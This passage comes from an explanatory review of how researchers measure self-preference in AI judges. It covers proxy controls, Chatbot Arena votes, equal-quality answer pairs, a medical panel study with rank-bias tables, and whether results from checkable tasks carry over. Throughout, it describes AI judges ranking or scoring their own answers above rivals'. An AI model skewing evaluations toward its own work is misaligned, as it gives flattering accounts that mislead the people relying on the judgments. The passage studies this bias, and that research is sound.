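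But the proxy control is also weaker there. In mathematics, experimenters can require the proxy to give the same wrong answer as the judge. AlpacaEval has no final answers to match, and a reply that is worse than the rival's may be slightly worse or nonsense. Suppose that the judge's reply is 0.5 units worse than the rival's and the proxy's is 3 units worse, on the scale of δ above. An unbiased judge would choose its own reply 38% of the time and the proxy's 5% of the time, an apparent excess of 33 points. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that this problem is greater for subjective tasks. Such differences in quality could account for some of the 22.9 points for Gemma-2-9B.

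The results for news summaries need a different explanation. Adding the negative excess back to the harmful rate shows that, even when neither summary was their own, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 voted for the one GPT-5 considered inferior 67% to 70% of the time. Either they judge summaries badly or GPT-5 applies different standards, so the negative figures are not evidence of a bias against their own work.

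### Human votes

Researchers can check an AI judge against human votes instead of relying on another model. Wataoka and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 chose its own reply in 58% of the pairs where people had preferred the other model's.

Noise in the votes could produce a figure like this. In Zheng and colleagues' study, experts agreed with one another on 81% of votes, excluding ties. Two people who each picked the better reply 90% of the time, independently, would agree about that often. Suppose the votes in Wataoka and colleagues' data were equally reliable. People preferred GPT-4's reply in 88% of those pairs, which would imply that it was really better in about 97%. With a 10% error rate, about four in five of the votes for the rival would then be mistakes, so a judge that always picked the better reply would have a harmful rate of about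 80%.

This calculation assumes that one reply is always better and that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every pair, when in fact they make more mistakes on close ones. Still, it shows that 58% is compatible with no bias. Collecting several votes per pair would help a good deal. If three independent voters all chose the rival's reply, the chance that they were wrong would be only about 4% in this example. But on an arena site, usually only the person who asked the question votes. More votes also wouldn't correct errors that people share, such as preferring confident or well-formatted replies.

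### Pairs built to be equal in quality

If two answers are equally good, a fair judge should have no reason to favour its own. Yang and colleagues used this idea to compare 20 models. Each model answered 100 questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the 2,000 answers for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. The scores run from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers to the same question count as equal if their average scores differ by no more than 0.25.

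One such pair concerned how to clean a showerhead. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi-K2-Thinking both recommended tying a bag of vinegar around it, and their answers scored 9.25 and 9.375. Yang and colleagues also required each judge to pick the better answer in at least 80% of pairs whose scores differed by 2.5 points or more, so that a judge choosing at random would not pass as unbiased.

The threshold of 0.25 points is small compared with the noise in the scores. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.54 points. If their errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between two averaged scores has a standard error of about 0.5 points, twice the threshold.

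This noise means that when a strong model's answer and a weak model's answer get the same score, the strong model's is probably better. Suppose that a strong model's answers have an average quality of 9, a weak model's have an average of 8, and both vary with a standard deviation of 0.5. If an answer from each scores 8.5, the strong model's was probably marked a little too low and the weak model's a little too high. On average, the strong model's answer is about 0.3 points better. A strong judge that correctly preferred its own answer would appear biased towards itself. Yang and colleagues report that more capable models often show at least as much self-preference as weaker ones, and some of this may come from pairs with equal scores but unequal quality.

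As a check on the method, three experts grouped 1,000 answers, chosen because their scores were close, into clusters of equal quality. The method and the experts agreed on whether a pair was equal 79.8% of the time. This is reasonable support for the method on average, but disagreement on one pair in five is a lot when the measured effects are around 10 points.

Two answers can also have equal total scores when one is more accurate and the other is clearer. A judge that gives accuracy more weight than the two scorers do has a legitimate reason to choose the first. Asking judges to compare answers on each quality separately reduced measured self-preference by 31.5% on average. The judges may have been less biased, or they may have weighted the qualities more like the scorers, who had used the same kind of breakdown.

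### A panel's verdict

Several judges can also serve as references for one another. Pombal and colleagues did this on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. They report that self-preference shifts models' scores by up to 10 points. On programming tests, where they had an answer key, the largest shift was about 7 points, for Llama 4 Maverick. But the HealthBench figure measures how far a judge deviates from the panel of judges, so it does not show whether the judge or the panel was right.

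Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, provide the most detailed panel study. They took 620 questions that practising doctors in the United States had submitted to a medical search service. Eight models answered every question, and the same eight then ranked all the answers from first to eighth, without names and in random order. For each answer,

rank bias = average place given by the seven other judges − place given by the judge that wrote it.

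If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it third, the bias is 1 place. All the judges rank the same text, so good answers alone don't give a model a high bias. The average bias was 1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The table's two columns of average places come from the study's win rates and rank biases.

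| Judge | Average place from the others | Average place from itself | Rank bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.7 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

The two Qwen judges usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, but still higher than the other judges did. A simple win rate would not have shown this bias. However, the measure has a ceiling for models that the other judges rank highly. They placed Claude Opus 5 second on average, so its score could not be much above 1 even if it ranked itself first every time, which it almost did. Its score of 0.97 is therefore not good evidence that it is less biased than GPT-5.6 Terra.

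The judges on the panel also favour their own answers, which slightly inflates the measured bias. When a judge moves its own answer up by d places, the other seven answers move down by d places in total, or d/7 each on average. If all eight judges do this, the other judges rank each answer d/7 places too low on average, and the measured bias is d + d/7. A measured bias of 1.22 places then corresponds to a real shift of 1.07.

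Ansari and colleagues also had the judges score each answer for accuracy, usefulness, sources, verifiability and completeness. These scores can conflict with the rankings. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points (out of 5) lower than the other judges did, but ranked them far higher. Raw scores mix strictness with self-preference, because a strict judge can give every answer a low score and still rank its own first.

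Removing the scoring criteria made little difference. The bias was 1.26 places when the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality alone. Showing the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias from 1.24 to 1.15 places on 200 questions. Labels had changed scores considerably in the experiment on story constraints. In a separate test of 200 simulated consultations, with a Mistral model as the patient, the bias was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, and did not clearly depend on conversation length.

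### When the panel is wrong

The study by Ansari and colleagues rules out some explanations, but not the possibility that a judge is right and the panel wrong. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol recommends one drug and the other seven models recommend another. When GPT-5.6 Sol judges the answers, it will probably still favor the first drug and rank its own answer at the top. It would do so without any preference for its own text, like the toy judge in the earlier sections, and it might be correct. The eight judges can't all be right, since they would then agree and show no bias, but the rankings don't show which are wrong. Ansari and colleagues have not finished the blinded review by doctors that could help settle this.

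A panel can underestimate or overestimate harmful self-preference. Suppose a judge's answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs. In the first case below, the judge also wrongly picks its own answer in 20 of the other 40, and the panel makes 15 of the same mistakes. In the second, the judge is right about every pair, but a less able panel fails to recognise 15 of the judge's 60 better answers.

| | Biased judge, panel shares its errors | Fair judge, weaker panel |
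|---|---|---|
| Pairs the judge deserves to win | 60 | 60 |
| Pairs the judge awards itself | 80 | 60 |
| Pairs the panel awards the judge | 75 | 45 |
| True bias score | 20 points | 0 points |
| Measured bias score | 5 points | 15 points |
| True harmful rate | 50% | 0% |
| Measured harmful rate | 20% | 27% |

The fair judge looks more biased than the biased one by both measures. Both cases are plausible. On the programming tests, a committee of judges from five developers still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as those of unrelated models, so it would often have counted those failures as successes. Chen, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash as references for models as large as 72B because stronger ones cost too much. They note that more capable models might have been more reliable references.

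A panel of models from other developers may not be neutral either. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Leakage*, describe a form of contamination that arises when a judge is related to the model that generated another model's training data. A panel member may then favour a model from a different developer because that model learned from its outputs or those of a related model. If the favoured model is the one under test, the panel will overrate its answers and understate its self-preference.

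Experimenters could measure how serious these problems are by testing the panels on tasks that do have a key, such as MATH500 or LiveCodeBench. They could hide the key, estimate each judge's harmful rate from a panel's verdicts, and compare the estimate with the true rate. If the two differed widely on mathematics, experimenters would have little reason to trust a panel on medical advice.

### Do findings from checkable tasks carry over?

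Chen, Wei and colleagues argue that their results should apply to open-ended tasks too, for two reasons. First, the likely causes of self-preference, such as familiarity with a style of writing or side effects of training, belong to the model and will be present whatever the task. Second, open-ended work contains checkable parts. For example, a judge of a persuasive essay has to assess its factual claims and logic as well as its style.

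Six judges appear in both halves of the reanalysis by Roytburg and colleagues, which allows a rough test of the first reason. The table compares the judges' excess self-preference in percentage points. The first column is a plain average over MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+.

| Judge | Tasks with a key | AlpacaEval | Translation | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.3 | −2.3 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.8 | 4.9 | 3.1 | 11.7 |
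| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.7 | 9.2 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.0 | 11.9 | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −1.1 | 6.8 | 3.1 | 9.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −2.5 | 22.9 | 8.1 | 12.3 |

The argument holds up fairly well for the Qwen models. The smallest has no excess on either kind of task, and the largest has the most on both. But the argument fails for the other two judges. Gemma-2-9B has the lowest average on tasks with an answer key and the highest excess on AlpacaEval. Testing it only on mathematics, facts and code would have suggested that it was safe to use as a judge of its own work.

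TruthfulQA makes the contrast sharper because, like MMLU, it consists largely of factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had no significant excess on MMLU, but on TruthfulQA they had excesses of 9 and 12 points. One possible reason is that a free-text answer leaves more room for a judge's taste than a choice among four options with a short explanation. Another is that the labels and proxies are less reliable without a key, so some of the excess reflects better answers. These data can't distinguish the two explanations, and the rival models also differed between the experiments.

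The second reason is sound, but the checkable parts may decide only a few verdicts. Suppose a judge overlooks a false claim in its own essay 40% of the time and in a rival's 20% of the time. If only one comparison in ten depends on a false claim, this difference changes the judge's verdict in about 2% of comparisons. A mild preference for familiar phrasing could affect every comparison. Overlooked false claims would change more verdicts in medicine, where one wrong dose can make an answer worthless. Doctors could check the claims in the answers that Ansari and colleagues collected and see whether each judge overlooks more false claims in its own answers than the other judges do.

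Chen, Wei and colleagues advise choosing a judge that performs well on the task itself. This should reduce the number of mistaken verdicts, and the lower harmful rates of the larger Qwen judges on AlpacaEval support it. But the judge would not necessarily be fairer when comparing its own answers with its competitors'. On AlpacaEval, the excess grew as the Qwen judges improved. In the medical study, GPT-5.6 Terra had the second-largest rank bias even though the panel rated its answers second-best.
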